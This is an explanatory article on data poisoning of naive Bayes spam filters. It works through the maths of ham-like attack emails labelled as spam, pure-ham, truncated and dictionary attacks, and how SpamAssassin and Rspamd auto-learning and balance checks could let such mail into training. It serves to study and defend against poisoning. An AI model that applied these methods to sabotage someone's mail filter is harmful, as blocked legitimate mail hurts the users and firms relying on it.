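# Data poisoning attacks on naive Bayes spam filters: retraining and initial training compared

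## How does a naive Bayes spam filter learn, and how does an attacker's email become training data?

A naive Bayes spam filter sorts email by comparing the words of each new message with those of older messages already labelled as spam (unwanted mail) or ham (legitimate mail). These labelled messages are the filter's only training data, so a sender who gets mail into the collection can change how the filter behaves. Security researchers use the term data poisoning for inserting chosen examples into a classifier's training data to degrade the classifier.

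A spammer can poison a spam filter by sending emails that read like ham but are certain to be labeled as spam. When the filter trains on them, it learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block mail that its owner wants. In the retraining scenario, a sound filter already exists, and the attack emails arrive with the next batch of training mail. In the initial-training scenario, the attack emails are already in the collection used to build the first filter.

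Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, date naive Bayes text classification to 1961, when it was used to assign subject categories to documents. Developers of spam filters began using it in the late 1990s. SpamBayes, an open-source filter, had over 700,000 downloads by 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it in their experiments for *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Bayesian classifiers are now mostly used as one part of a larger mail filter, such as the open-source SpamAssassin or Rspamd. SpamAssassin's developers released version 4.0.2 in August 2025 and then turned mainly to fixing bugs in it. Rspamd reached version 4.2.2 in October 2026, according to its changelog (Rspamd, 2026).

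### From an email to a list of counts

The filter first splits an email into tokens. A token is one occurrence of a word, so an email that contains "free" three times has three tokens of that word. The filter then ignores the order of the tokens and keeps only how often each word occurs. The result is called a bag of words.

To write this down, fix a dictionary of N words. An email becomes a vector

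x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_N),

where xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in it. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes*, who defined the two scenarios in the form given below, used a dictionary of 19,080 words. They had first cut words down to their stems and dropped very common ones. With a dictionary of that size, nearly every entry in the vector of a single email is zero.

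A good deal gets lost on the way. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the example of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", which a spammer could recast as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The meaning has changed completely, but a filter that looks at single words cannot tell the two apart. (To be strict, the second version has one extra "you". A filter that counts occurrences registers that one token; a filter that records only whether a word is present registers no difference.)

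### The decision rule

The filter holds two models, one of ham and one of spam. Each is a list of N probabilities that add up to one. The i-th probability, λᵢ|c, is the probability that a token picked at random from class c is word i, where c is h (ham) or s (spam). The filter also holds two priors, α_h and α_s, which are the probabilities that an email is ham or spam before its words are considered.

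Bayes' rule turns these into the quantity of interest, the probability of a class given the email:

P(c | x) = P(c) · P(x | c) / P(x).

The denominator is the same for both classes, so it drops out of the comparison. That leaves P(x | c), the probability that class c would produce this collection of words. Nobody has enough email to estimate it for every possible collection. The filter therefore makes the "naive" assumption that words occur independently within a class, so the probability of the collection is the product of the probabilities of its words. This assumption is false ("York" follows "New" far more often than it would by chance), but it reduces the problem to estimating N numbers per class.

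Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store, so implementations add logarithms instead. The filter chooses the class c with the larger value of

log α_c + Σᵢ xᵢ log λᵢ|c.

The textbook chapter *Naive Bayes text classification* offers a plain reading of this sum: the prior and each term are weights, and the total measures how much evidence there is for the class. With only two classes, one can subtract the ham total from the spam total and get a single score:

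log(α_s / α_h) + Σᵢ xᵢ log(λᵢ|s / λᵢ|h).

The filter marks the email as spam if the score is above zero. Every word now has one fixed weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ham.

Suppose the two classes are equally common and the filter has seen 10,000 tokens from each. "Free" appeared 50 times in spam and 5 times in ham, so its weight is log 10, or about 2.3. "Meeting" appeared twice in spam and 40 times in ham, so its weight is log(1/20), or about −3.0. An email containing each word once scores −0.7 and goes to the inbox. A second "free" raises the score to 1.6, and the filter marks the email as spam. The score doesn't depend on whether the words make sense together or who would plausibly write them.

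### Learning by counting

The weights in that example came from division, and training a naive Bayes filter involves little else. The prior α_c is the share of the training emails that carry label c. For the word probabilities, the filter pours all the training emails of a class into one heap and works out what fraction of the tokens in the heap are word i:

λᵢ|c = (occurrences of word i in class c) / (all tokens in class c).

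The spam pool is the set of all emails labelled spam that the filter trains on, regardless of who sent them or why.

Taken literally, the formula breaks down on rare words. If "invoice" never occurs in the spam pool, its spam probability is zero, and a single zero wipes out the whole product. One "invoice" would then prove an email to be ham, whatever the rest of it contained. The usual cure is to pretend that every word in the dictionary has occurred slightly more often than it did. With an added count of ε,

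λᵢ|c = (occurrences of word i in class c + ε) / (all tokens in class c + εN).

Jurafsky and Martin describe the common choice ε = 1, known as add-one or Laplace smoothing. Miller and colleagues used one millionth instead.

The choice of smoothing can greatly change how much a word counts. Suppose a word occurs ten times in the ham pool and never in the spam pool, and the two pools are the same size. Under add-one smoothing, the word favours ham by 11 to 1. With ε at one millionth, it favours ham by about ten million to one, so a single such word can outweigh a long list of spam words. This evidence is also fragile, since one planted occurrence in the spam pool would cut the ratio to about 10 to 1.

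Naive Bayes is appealing partly because it trains in one pass through the mail, in time proportional to the amount of text. Updating it takes even less computation, because the filter only adds the new counts to the old ones and divides again. The order in which emails arrived does not affect the result.

### Variants in working filters

Real filters depart from this procedure in various ways. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, a 2006 comparison, tested five versions of naive Bayes and criticized the anti-spam literature for not always acknowledging that there is more than one. The rule above is the multinomial version, which Miller and colleagues attacked and defended. Most of the earlier poisoning results come from SpamBayes, which works differently enough that its numbers do not apply directly to the multinomial version.

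SpamBayes counts emails where the multinomial filter counts tokens. A word that occurs fifty times in one message counts once. For each word w the filter compares two fractions, the share of spam emails that contain w and the share of ham emails that do, and computes

P_S(w) = (spam share) / (spam share + ham share).

A value near 1 indicates spam and a value near 0 indicates ham. The filter then pulls this raw score towards a preset default, more strongly for words it has seen less often. To judge a new email, it takes up to 150 of the tokens with the most extreme scores and combines those scores into a number between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent significance tests. By default, SpamBayes labels an email ham if this number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between. Nelson and colleagues argue that a large number of unsure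 emails is nearly as bad for the user as misclassified ones.

Rspamd also departs from single words by using combinations of nearby words as tokens. It merges their scores with the inverse chi-square distribution, a method from the same family as the one in SpamBayes. By default, it used to combine words within a five-word window. In July 2024 it cut the window to two words, after tests in which the smaller window did as well or better with about a quarter of the storage (Rspamd, 2024). To imitate ham against such a filter, an attacker has to copy short phrases as well as vocabulary. In all these filters, though, a feature looks more like spam the more often it appears in messages labelled spam.

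### How the attacker's mail gets its label

The attacker never touches the label. The defender's own system attaches it, and it can do so in several ways.

Miller and colleagues start with the sending address. Mail operators keep blacklists of internet addresses known to send spam, and a system may treat every email from those addresses as certain spam without examining the text. An attacker who controls a blacklisted address can therefore add emails of their choosing to the training data as spam, but only if the server accepts them. Many servers refuse connections from blacklisted addresses, and a refused email never becomes training data. The attacker can instead send to a spam trap, an address that no real person uses, left where spammers will find it. The trap's operator accepts every email and counts it as spam.

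Users may also label the training set by hand. Nelson and colleagues point out that these users will label the attack emails as spam, correctly, because nobody asked for them. Careful labelling doesn't prevent the attack, because the harm comes from the words in the email and not from a wrong label. An organisation that retrains on all the mail it receives will also train on the attack emails. Even a filter that retrains only on its own mistakes is vulnerable, because the attacker may be able to write emails that the current filter misclassifies, for example by making them resemble ham.

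Finally, a filter can label mail for itself. SpamAssassin adds up points from a large set of rules, many of them handwritten, and can feed its Bayesian part automatically from the results. An older administrators' guide, *Slamming Spam*, gives this automatic learning as switched on by default. The current documentation of SpamAssassin sets out the conditions:

- An email must score above 12 points for the filter to learn it as spam, and below 0.1 to learn it as ham.
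- At least 3 of the points for spam must come from the header and at least 3 from the body.
- Points from the Bayesian rules themselves do not count towards these totals.

The last condition keeps the classifier from training on its own classifications. The body requirement makes poisoning harder, because an email whose text is pure ham is unlikely to earn 3 points from its body. An attacker would probably have to mix in something spammy. Barreno and colleagues describe attack emails that combine a spam component with benign words. Administrators can weaken the safeguard by flagging particular rules as signs of spam safe enough to waive the split between header and body.

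Rspamd has more cautious defaults. Its documented default configuration includes automatic learning only as a commented-out sample, so an administrator has to turn it on. The sample settings train the filter on emails scoring 6 points or more as spam and on those scoring −0.5 or less as ham. A balance check pauses learning for either class when its count of learned messages exceeds the other's by more than about 11 per cent. This limits attempts to flood the spam class, although the check counts messages regardless of their length.

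Another condition in Rspamd may help an attacker. To avoid repeatedly learning the same lesson, the filter does not learn an email as spam if its Bayesian classifier has already marked it as spam. The classifier will not have marked a typical ham-like attack email, so if other rules push that email's score over the threshold, it passes this check, while much ordinary spam does not. SpamAssassin has a similar option, off by default, which restricts automatic learning to emails on which the classifier disagreed. Neither project's documentation discusses poisoning in this connection, and it is not known how often such an attack email would reach the threshold on a live server.

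### The contamination assumption

Nelson and colleagues combined these routes into one premise, which they called the contamination assumption. It holds that the attacker can send emails that the victim will use for training. They restricted it in two ways. The attacker can write any email body but does not control the headers, which record details such as the sender and the route. The victim also always trains on attack emails as spam.

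Both restrictions limit what the attacker can do. SpamBayes draws tokens from headers as well as bodies, so an attacker with free control of the headers could poison those tokens too. In the experiments, Nelson and colleagues gave most attack emails an empty header and the rest a complete header copied from a randomly chosen real spam. This is somewhat stricter than in practice, where a sender at least writes the subject line. An attacker who could get emails into the training data labeled as ham would be more powerful, because they could teach the filter to let spam through. Barreno and colleagues add that ham labels would add little for an attacker who only wants to block good mail.

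The assumption favors the attacker in one respect, since it ignores the possibility that somebody inspects the training data and removes suspicious emails. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this and replied that an attacker could adjust the emails to get past checks on size or word distribution, but they did not explore this further. Ten years later, Miller and colleagues kept the central premise that attack emails enter the training data labeled "spam" and that the ham is clean.

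### Where this attack sits among others

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems partly by what the attacker can influence and what kind of error results. A causative attack changes the filter by altering its training data, while an exploratory attack looks for weaknesses in the filter without changing it. An integrity attack gets bad mail through, while an availability attack makes the filter block good mail. Sending ham-like emails for the filter to learn as spam is a causative availability attack. The much more common good-word attack, in which a spammer pads a spam message with innocent words so that it gets past the filter, is an exploratory integrity attack. The emails may look alike, but the good-word spammer wants the message delivered, whereas the poisoner is content for it to land in the spam folder. The poisoner benefits later, once enough legitimate mail goes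 missing. The user may then switch the filter off and see all the spam, or a firm may never receive a bid from the poisoner's competitor.

### The two scenarios in set notation

The definitions of Miller and colleagues need four sets of emails, each email being a count vector as above. (The letters are simplified from theirs.)

- H is the clean ham.
- S is the clean spam.
- B is an additional batch of emails that all carry the label "spam". It may consist of real spam, of attack emails or of a mixture.
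- A is the set of attack emails within B, which may be empty.

The spam pool, P = S ∪ B, contains every email labelled spam. In both scenarios the filter estimates its spam model from P and its ham model from H, but the scenarios differ in which emails the defender can tell apart.

| | Retraining scenario | Initial-training scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender holds | H, S and B as separate sets | H and P |
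| Filter available beforehand | one built from H and S, free of poison | none |
| What the defender does not know | which emails in B, if any, belong to A | which emails in P, if any, belong to A |

For retraining, Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that updates SpamBayes about once a week on everyone's incoming mail. Each week's mail is a new B. The initial-training scenario applies to an organisation that trains its first filter on an archive of old mail, some of which came from addresses an attacker controlled.

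Training only adds up counts, so an undefended filter learns the same word probabilities from the same H and P whether the attack emails arrived last week or were there from the start. The timing does matter to a defender, who at retraining can use a filter known to be sound to check the suspect batch. At initial training there is no such filter and no separate batch to suspect, which is why Miller and colleagues call it the more challenging case.

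The two scenarios are less distinct in practice, because the retraining scenario assumes that S is clean. If a weekly update lets in some attack emails unnoticed, the defender will treat them as part of S the following week. From then on, the defender is close to the initial-training scenario, because the filter they trust has already been trained on attack emails.

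## What do ham-like emails labelled as spam do to the filter's word probabilities?

The filter counts ham-like attack emails along with the real spam, so the spam probability it learns for each word is a weighted average of the word's frequency in the attack emails and its frequency in the real spam. The consequences below follow from this counting rule and the filter's decision rule, and readers can check them with a calculator.

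### The blend

Write hᵢ for the probability of word i under the ham model and sᵢ for its probability under a spam model built from clean spam alone. Suppose the clean spam contains T_S tokens and the attack emails contain T_A. The token share of the attack, meaning the fraction of the spam pool's tokens that come from attack emails, is

ρ = T_A / (T_S + T_A).

If word i makes up a fraction aᵢ of the attack's tokens, it occurs sᵢT_S + aᵢT_A times in the whole pool. Dividing by the total number of tokens gives the spam probability that the filter actually learns:

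sᵢ′ = (1 − ρ)sᵢ + ρaᵢ.

This holds whatever the attacker writes. (Smoothing adds a correction, which is negligible when the added count is tiny.)

In a pure-ham attack, the attacker draws the words from the ham model, so aᵢ equals hᵢ on average and

sᵢ′ = (1 − ρ)sᵢ + ρhᵢ.

Such emails are easy to produce. Jurafsky and Martin point out that naive Bayes can generate artificial documents if one picks a class and then picks words from that class's distribution. Miller and colleagues made their attack emails this way, giving each one the length of a randomly chosen spam email from the training set and drawing its words independently from the ham model. The emails would look like gibberish to a person, but they are ordinary ham by the filter's measure. Because their lengths match those of real spam, ρ is close to the attack's share of the emails in the pool. It is about one half when there are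 as many attack emails as clean spam emails.

When attack emails are longer, their share of the tokens can be much larger than their share of the messages. Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes with emails that each contained about 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups. With 204 emails, the attack made up 2 per cent of the training messages but contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. For a filter that counts tokens, ρ would be above 0.86.

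The formula gives an average, which describes common words well even when the attack is small, but rare words only once the attack is large. If a word makes up one in 100,000 ham tokens and the attack contains 10,000 tokens, the word will be missing from the attack about nine times out of ten, in which case the filter keeps all its old evidence about that word.

### Why legitimate mail suffers first

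A token of word i favours ham by log(hᵢ/sᵢ′). The blend contains at least ρhᵢ, so this evidence can never exceed log(1/ρ), however typical of ham the word is. The blend also contains at least (1 − ρ)sᵢ, which protects the other side: a token's evidence for spam falls by at most log(1/(1 − ρ)). With natural logarithms, the two bounds come to this:

| Token share ρ | Most that one token can favour ham | The same as a logarithm | Most that one token's spam evidence can fall |
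|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 to 1 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Small doses of ham-like emails labelled as spam mainly weaken the words that are the strongest evidence for ham. In the clean filter, a word such as a colleague's name might be 1,000 times more probable in ham than in spam. At ρ = 0.01, that ratio drops to about 91 to 1. A ratio of 9 to 1 drops only to 8.3 to 1, and the ratios for spam words barely change.

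Above one half, the larger figure in the table is the one for spam. Under a pure-ham attack, however, the learned probability sᵢ′ always lies between sᵢ and hᵢ, so a word that was more common in spam than in ham remains evidence of spam, though weaker evidence. The larger figure therefore doesn't mean that spam starts getting through.

*Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) uses the first bound to make the ratio of two distributions' densities easier to estimate from samples. This ratio can grow without limit where the second density is small. The paper mixes a fraction α of the first distribution into the second, so that the ratio can never exceed 1/α. A pure-ham attacker likewise mixes ham into the spam training data, with α equal to ρ, and so removes the large ratios that kept good mail out of the spam folder.

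The second bound concerns dilution, which an attacker can also try on its own. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, trained a naive Bayes filter on spam emails whose body was a single random eight-letter string, such as HLAHEJGE. These emails contain no ham words, so they can only dilute the spam words. Before the attack, the filter caught 99.80 per cent of the spam in a test collection. After training on 341,700 of these emails, a hundred for every real spam in the collection, it still caught nearly 97 per cent and made slightly fewer mistakes on ham. Graham-Cumming judged the attack real but impractical, though he noted that against a filter that counts words, it would need fewer emails if each contained many random strings.

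### A filter with four words

This example uses a filter with only four words in its dictionary. For convenience, evidence for ham now counts as positive, which reverses the sign of the earlier score. The filter therefore blocks an email when its total score is below zero. Spam and ham are equally common at the start.

| Word | Ham probability | Clean spam probability | Learned spam probability at ρ = 0.5 | Evidence for ham, clean | Evidence for ham at ρ = 0.5 |
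|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | +2.20 | +0.59 |
| report | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | +2.20 | +0.59 |
| free | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.265 | −1.73 | −1.20 |
| pills | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.235 | −3.11 | −2.46 |

If a colleague sends the email "meeting report free", the clean filter scores it 2.20 + 2.20 − 1.73 = +2.67 and delivers it. After a pure-ham attack with ρ = 0.5, the score is −0.02 and the filter blocks it. The evidence for ham from "meeting" and "report" has fallen by 1.61 each, nearly three quarters, while the evidence for spam from "free" has fallen by only 0.53.

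The score of the spam email "free pills pills" rises from −7.95 to −6.13, a change of 1.83 (the figures are rounded). It is still far from the score needed to reach the inbox.

If the filter recalculates its class priors, the attack also shifts every email's score toward spam. Suppose that 1,000 attack emails join 1,000 ham and 1,000 clean spam emails, all of equal length. Two thirds of the training emails are then labelled spam, so every new email starts with a score of log(1/2), or −0.69. This lowers the score of "meeting report free" to −0.72. It also reverses part of the spam email's earlier shift toward ham.

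The prior depends on the number of attack emails and the word probabilities on the number of tokens, so an attacker who sends a few very long emails changes the word probabilities a lot but barely changes the prior. The filter applies the prior only once per email, so it matters most for short messages. SpamBayes avoids the prior's effect because its word scores correct for the size of each class and it adds no class prior.

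When three-word ham emails are drawn at random from the ham model and the priors are equal, the clean four-word filter blocks an email only if at least two of its words are "free" or "pills", which happens 2.8 per cent of the time. At ρ = 0.5 a single such word is enough, and the filter blocks 27.1 per cent. The poisoned filter also catches more spam. The share of three-word spam emails, drawn from the clean spam model, that it lets through falls from 2.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In their experiments on SpamBayes, however, Nelson and colleagues found only a marginal effect on spam.

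### The limit of the pure-ham attack

However much pure-ham poison arrives, an email drawn from the ham model still favours ham on average. The average evidence per token of such an email is

Σᵢ hᵢ log(hᵢ/sᵢ′).

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ham model from the blend, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. As long as the pool contains some real spam whose words differ from those of ham, the blend differs from the ham model, so the average stays above zero.

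In computational linguistics, this quantity is called the skew divergence. Lee introduced it in *Measures of Distributional Similarity* (1999) to compare nouns by the verbs they occur with. The ordinary divergence fails when one noun occurs with a verb that the other never does, and mixing a little of the first distribution into the second (1 per cent in Lee's tests) prevents this. In *Quantum Skew Divergence* (2013), Audenaert proved bounds for a generalisation to quantum states that includes ordinary probabilities as a special case. Applied to the spam filter, these bounds put the average ham evidence per token between zero and log(1/ρ). The average reaches log(1/ρ) only if ham and clean spam have no words in common.

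In the four-word filter, the average per token is 1.78 when the filter is clean, 0.38 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.03 at ρ = 0.9. It never reaches zero, but at 0.03 the prior can easily outweigh it. If 9,000 attack emails join 1,000 ham and 1,000 clean spam emails of equal length, the prior starts every new email at −2.30, and an average ham email needs about 76 tokens to offset this.

*Adversarial Bias* (2025), a study of poisoning that makes classifiers treat groups of people unfairly, separates the effect on word probabilities from the effect on priors in its analysis of naive Bayes. Its theorem assumes that the poisoned data contain equal numbers of each class, so the priors cancel, and its proof relies on the features losing their correlation with the label as the amount of poison grows without limit. Under a pure-ham attack, the words also stop distinguishing the classes in the limit. But the classes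 don't stay equal in size, so a filter that recalculates its priors then decides by the prior alone, which favours spam.

The calculation treats an email as a random sample of ham words, so the average nearly always decides how a long email is classified. But the words in a real email depend on its topic. A pharmacy newsletter or an invoice for a software licence can contain many words that are rare in ham as a whole. A poisoned filter blocks such mail first, because those words still count fully or almost fully against it after the words that used to offset them have lost their weight.

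### Why the truncated attack is stronger

A pure-ham attacker wastes some tokens on words that already have high spam scores, such as "free" and "pills". In a filter that counts tokens, the word probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of these words leaves less for the others. Such words do not weaken an attack on SpamBayes because, as Nelson and colleagues observed, adding one word to an attack email does not change the score of any other. They concluded that the ideal attack email contains every possible word.

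The truncated attack uses only words that are more probable in ham than in spam. For Miller and colleagues, these were 8,645 of the 19,080 dictionary words. The attacker has to know something about the clean spam model as well as the ham model to pick them.

In the four-word filter, the attacker keeps "meeting" and "report" and uses each for half of the tokens. The filter then learns a spam probability for "meeting" of

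0.05(1 − ρ) + 0.5ρ.

This spam probability exceeds the ham probability of 0.45 once ρ is above about 0.89, and "meeting" then becomes evidence for spam. A pure-ham attack can't do this at any strength, because it can only raise the spam probability of "meeting" towards 0.45, never past it.

The same happens in a dictionary of any size. Let K be the total ham probability of the words that the attacker keeps, which is 0.9 in the example. A kept word has probability hᵢ/K in the attack, so it can favour ham by at most log(K/ρ). When ρ exceeds K, this limit is negative, so every kept word favours spam. Words that also occur in clean spam, such as "meeting", start to favour spam at a slightly lower ρ.

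At moderate strength, the truncated attack has little advantage over the pure-ham attack. With ρ = 0.5 and equal priors, "meeting report free" scores −0.05 under the truncated attack and −0.02 under the pure-ham attack, and the filter blocks 27.1 per cent of three-word ham emails under both. At ρ = 0.9, the filter still blocks 27.1 per cent under the pure-ham attack, because emails containing only "meeting" and "report" keep a small positive score. Under the truncated attack, it blocks about 79 per cent, including all emails containing only those two words.

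Even under the truncated attack, the average evidence per ham token is positive, at 0.02, because the divergence can't be negative for any spam model. The attack does change which words supply the evidence. It contains no "free", so the word's learned spam probability has fallen to 0.045, below its ham probability of 0.08, and "free" now counts in favour of ham. Ordinary ham emails score slightly below zero, while the few that contain "free" score well above it and keep the average positive. A spammer can now also use "free" to get mail delivered.

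### Filters that count emails

Filters such as SpamBayes record only whether a word is present, so the blend of clean and attack data is weighted by the number of emails rather than tokens. If attack emails make up a fraction f of the spam pool and all contain word w, the share of spam emails containing w rises from its clean value p to (1 − f)p + f.

Newsome, Karp and Song derived a result of this form in *Paragraph* (2006), for attacks on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise internet worms from samples of network traffic. Suppose decoys sent by the attacker make up a fraction N of the suspicious samples. The worm's true features, which are in every real sample, then appear in only a fraction 1 − N of the pool. A decoy feature that the attacker also puts into a fraction β of the real worm samples appears in N + (1 − N)β. They suggested that a spammer could do something similar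 with the jargon of one profession or the phrases of a job offer, where blocking an email would seriously harm the victim. Nelson and colleagues objected that some of the assumptions do not fit SpamBayes, because it also uses words that point to ham, whereas Polygraph uses only features that point to a worm.

According to the formula for counted emails, rare words are the easiest to shift. Suppose 204 attack emails, each containing a whole dictionary, are added to 5,000 clean spam emails, so that f is about 0.04. A common ham word that occurs in 30 per cent of the ham and 5 per cent of the clean spam goes from a raw SpamBayes score of 0.14 to 0.23, so it remains a sign of ham. A rare word that occurs in 1 per cent of the ham and 0.1 per cent of the clean spam goes from 0.09 to 0.80 and becomes a sign of spam.

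Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, attribute much of the weakness of SpamBayes to rare words. A few emails can't change the estimates for common words, but most words are rare. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate email, but several of them probably will. An attacker who shifts the estimates for all the rare words at once therefore affects nearly every email.

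### One word distribution for two kinds of email

Miller and colleagues instead blame the naive Bayes filter's use of a single word distribution for each class, which means that all mail labelled spam contributes to the same word probabilities. If half of the tokens come from people selling pills and half from an attacker imitating office mail, the filter stores the average of the two and can't record that they are different kinds of email.

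At ρ = 0.5 the four-word filter learns spam probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.265 and 0.235. Under this model, a typical spam email mixes meetings, reports, free offers and pills in roughly even proportions, which neither the real spammers nor the attacker would send. The blended model also describes real spam less well than the clean model does. It gives "free pills pills" a probability of 0.015, about a sixth of the clean model's 0.091.

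Adding clean ham to the training data would not repair this, because the ham probabilities were already correct and the damage is in the spam model. Adding clean spam would help by lowering ρ, but the attacker can raise it again by sending more attack emails.

Huang and colleagues point to a closely related weakness, the independence assumption. Words in the poisoned pool are not independent, because an email that contains "pills" is likely to contain "free" and unlikely to contain "meeting". This pattern reveals the attack, but a filter that estimates each word's probability separately discards it. Li, Miller and colleagues (2021) add in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* that poisoned examples are generally untypical of the class they are labelled as and often typical of another. A model that uses two or more word distributions for spam could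 therefore assign the attack emails to one of them and leave the distribution for real spam nearly unchanged.

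## How much poison does it take?

Published answers range from about ten attack emails to more than 20,000. The studies tested different filters and used different attack emails, some as long as ordinary spam and others containing an entire dictionary. Two of the answers, 101 emails and roughly 20,000, come from experiments on the same collection of mail.

That collection is the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which Cormack and Lynam compiled for the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of public tests of search and filtering software. It contains 92,189 emails, of which 39,399 are ham and 52,790 are spam. Its core is internal mail from the energy company Enron, which became public after investigators subpoenaed it. The compilers added spam from other sources and took care that no obvious artefact distinguished it from the other mail. Both experiments therefore tested filters on office mail from the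 early 2000s.

### Twenty thousand emails of ordinary length

Miller and colleagues trained their filter on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam emails from this corpus and tested it on another 2,000 ham and 1,994 spam. They then added as many as 100,000 pure-ham attack emails, each the length of a real spam email. In the retraining scenario, the undefended filter's accuracy fell rapidly only once the attack exceeded about 20,000 emails. At that size, there were two and a half attack emails for every clean spam email, and the attack's token share ρ was about 0.71.

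The bound on ham evidence helps explain why the filter kept working for so long. At ρ = 0.71, no token can favour ham by more than 1.4 to 1. But a ham email of a few hundred tokens has many that favour ham slightly, and their effects add up.

The naive Bayes filter tolerates more poison than a classifier that goes by the majority label among similar emails would. Beyond 8,000 attack emails, most of the ham-like emails in the training data are labeled "spam", so the majority-label classifier would already block ham. Naive Bayes compares each email with the average of the whole spam pool, and the real spam in the pool keeps that average some distance from ham.

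The truncated attack, which used only words more common in ham than in spam, reduced accuracy faster. Miller and colleagues tried it only at retraining. They reasoned that before the first filter exists, even its designer doesn't know what clean spam looks like, so an attacker could hardly pick the right words. They did repeat the pure-ham attack in the initial-training scenario, and the undefended filter again did badly at high attack strengths. This is expected, because the filter learns from the same counts in both scenarios.

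### How SpamBayes scores an email

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, which gives each word w the raw score P_S(w) described earlier, between 0 for ham and 1 for spam. It then smooths this score to avoid drawing strong conclusions from rare words:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P_S(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, x is the score of a word that appears in none of them, and s sets how much weight x gets.

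Suppose that x is 0.5, s is 1, and the filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails. A word that has occurred in one ham email and no spam has a raw score of 0 and a smoothed score of 0.25. If 101 attack emails containing the word are then added to the spam, its smoothed score rises to about 0.985. Smoothing offers little protection here because its effect shrinks as a word occurs in more training emails, and the attack adds 101 of them.

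To judge a new email, SpamBayes combines its most extreme word scores, 150 at most, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. If n words remain, it calculates

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ log f(w)) and S = 1 − F(−2 Σ log(1 − f(w))),

where F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. H is close to 1 when the words point to spam, and S is close to 1 when they point to ham. The final score is

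I = (1 + H − S) / 2.

The filter compares I with its two thresholds and labels the email ham, unsure or spam. In long emails, the filter uses only the most extreme words, which helps the attacker. A poisoned word with a score of 0.985 can push a common word that points only moderately to ham out of the calculation.

### A dictionary in every email

In a dictionary attack, every attack email contains a long list of words that might appear in somebody's legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues tried the 98,568-word dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet postings. The two lists share about 61,000 words. For comparison, the researchers also simulated an "optimal" attack that no real attacker could carry out, in which each email contains every word the victim could receive.

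The experiments used 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and measured the damage by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the mail is held back in turn for testing and the filter is trained on the rest. With 101 attack emails, or 1 per cent of the training messages, the Usenet version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of the ham. The Aspell version did less damage because the Aspell dictionary lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in email. The optimal attack soon made the filter label all ham as spam.

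*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a doctoral thesis covering the same experiments, reports that the size of the training set and its proportion of spam made little difference. The effect depended mainly on the percentage of messages that were attack emails, so a small mailbox should need very few of them. Barreno and colleagues later published full results for mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, where one per cent is about ten emails.

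| Attack at 1% of messages | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam | Spam labelled spam | Spam labelled unsure | Spam labelled ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% | 18% | 2.6% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the Usenet attack, more than half of the ham did not get the right label. But the filter caught nearly all the spam, up from 80 per cent, so a user who watched only the spam would think the filter had improved.

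A single accuracy figure can also understate the damage. When the ham and spam results are averaged and "unsure" counts as an error, accuracy falls only from 88.5 per cent without an attack to 82 per cent under the Aspell attack, even though a third of the ham is no longer labelled ham. Miller and colleagues measured accuracy over ham and spam together, on a test set that was half spam. Their filter may therefore have begun to recognise less ham before the attack reached 20,000 emails, with better detection of spam partly offsetting the loss in accuracy.

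### Why 101 emails can match 20,000

The two attacks are about the same size when measured in words. The 204 Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all 10,000 original emails together, so an ordinary email in that experiment had around 290 tokens, and a Usenet email was on average more than 300 times as long.

| | Nelson and colleagues, Usenet attack | Miller and colleagues, pure-ham attack |
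|---|---|---|
| Attack emails | 101 | 20,000 |
| Length of each | 90,000 words | same as a real spam email |
| Share of all training messages | 1% | 56% |
| Share of the spam pool's tokens | at least 76% | about 71% |

(The 76 per cent is a minimum because it treats all the original mail, ham included, as if it belonged to the spam pool.)

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and grant that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect, but they argue that the number of messages is more visible. Which of the two a defender notices depends on what the defender's software counts. Rspamd's balance check counts messages. With 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam emails already learned, its 11 per cent margin would stop a pure-ham attack after about 900 emails, unless more ham arrived in the meantime. It would let all 101 dictionary emails through.

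Limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from each message would force an attacker to send more emails to deliver the same content. Mason (2008) wondered how big the attack messages had to be and suggested such a limit in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, an attacker would need at least 90 emails to deliver the contents of a single Usenet email.

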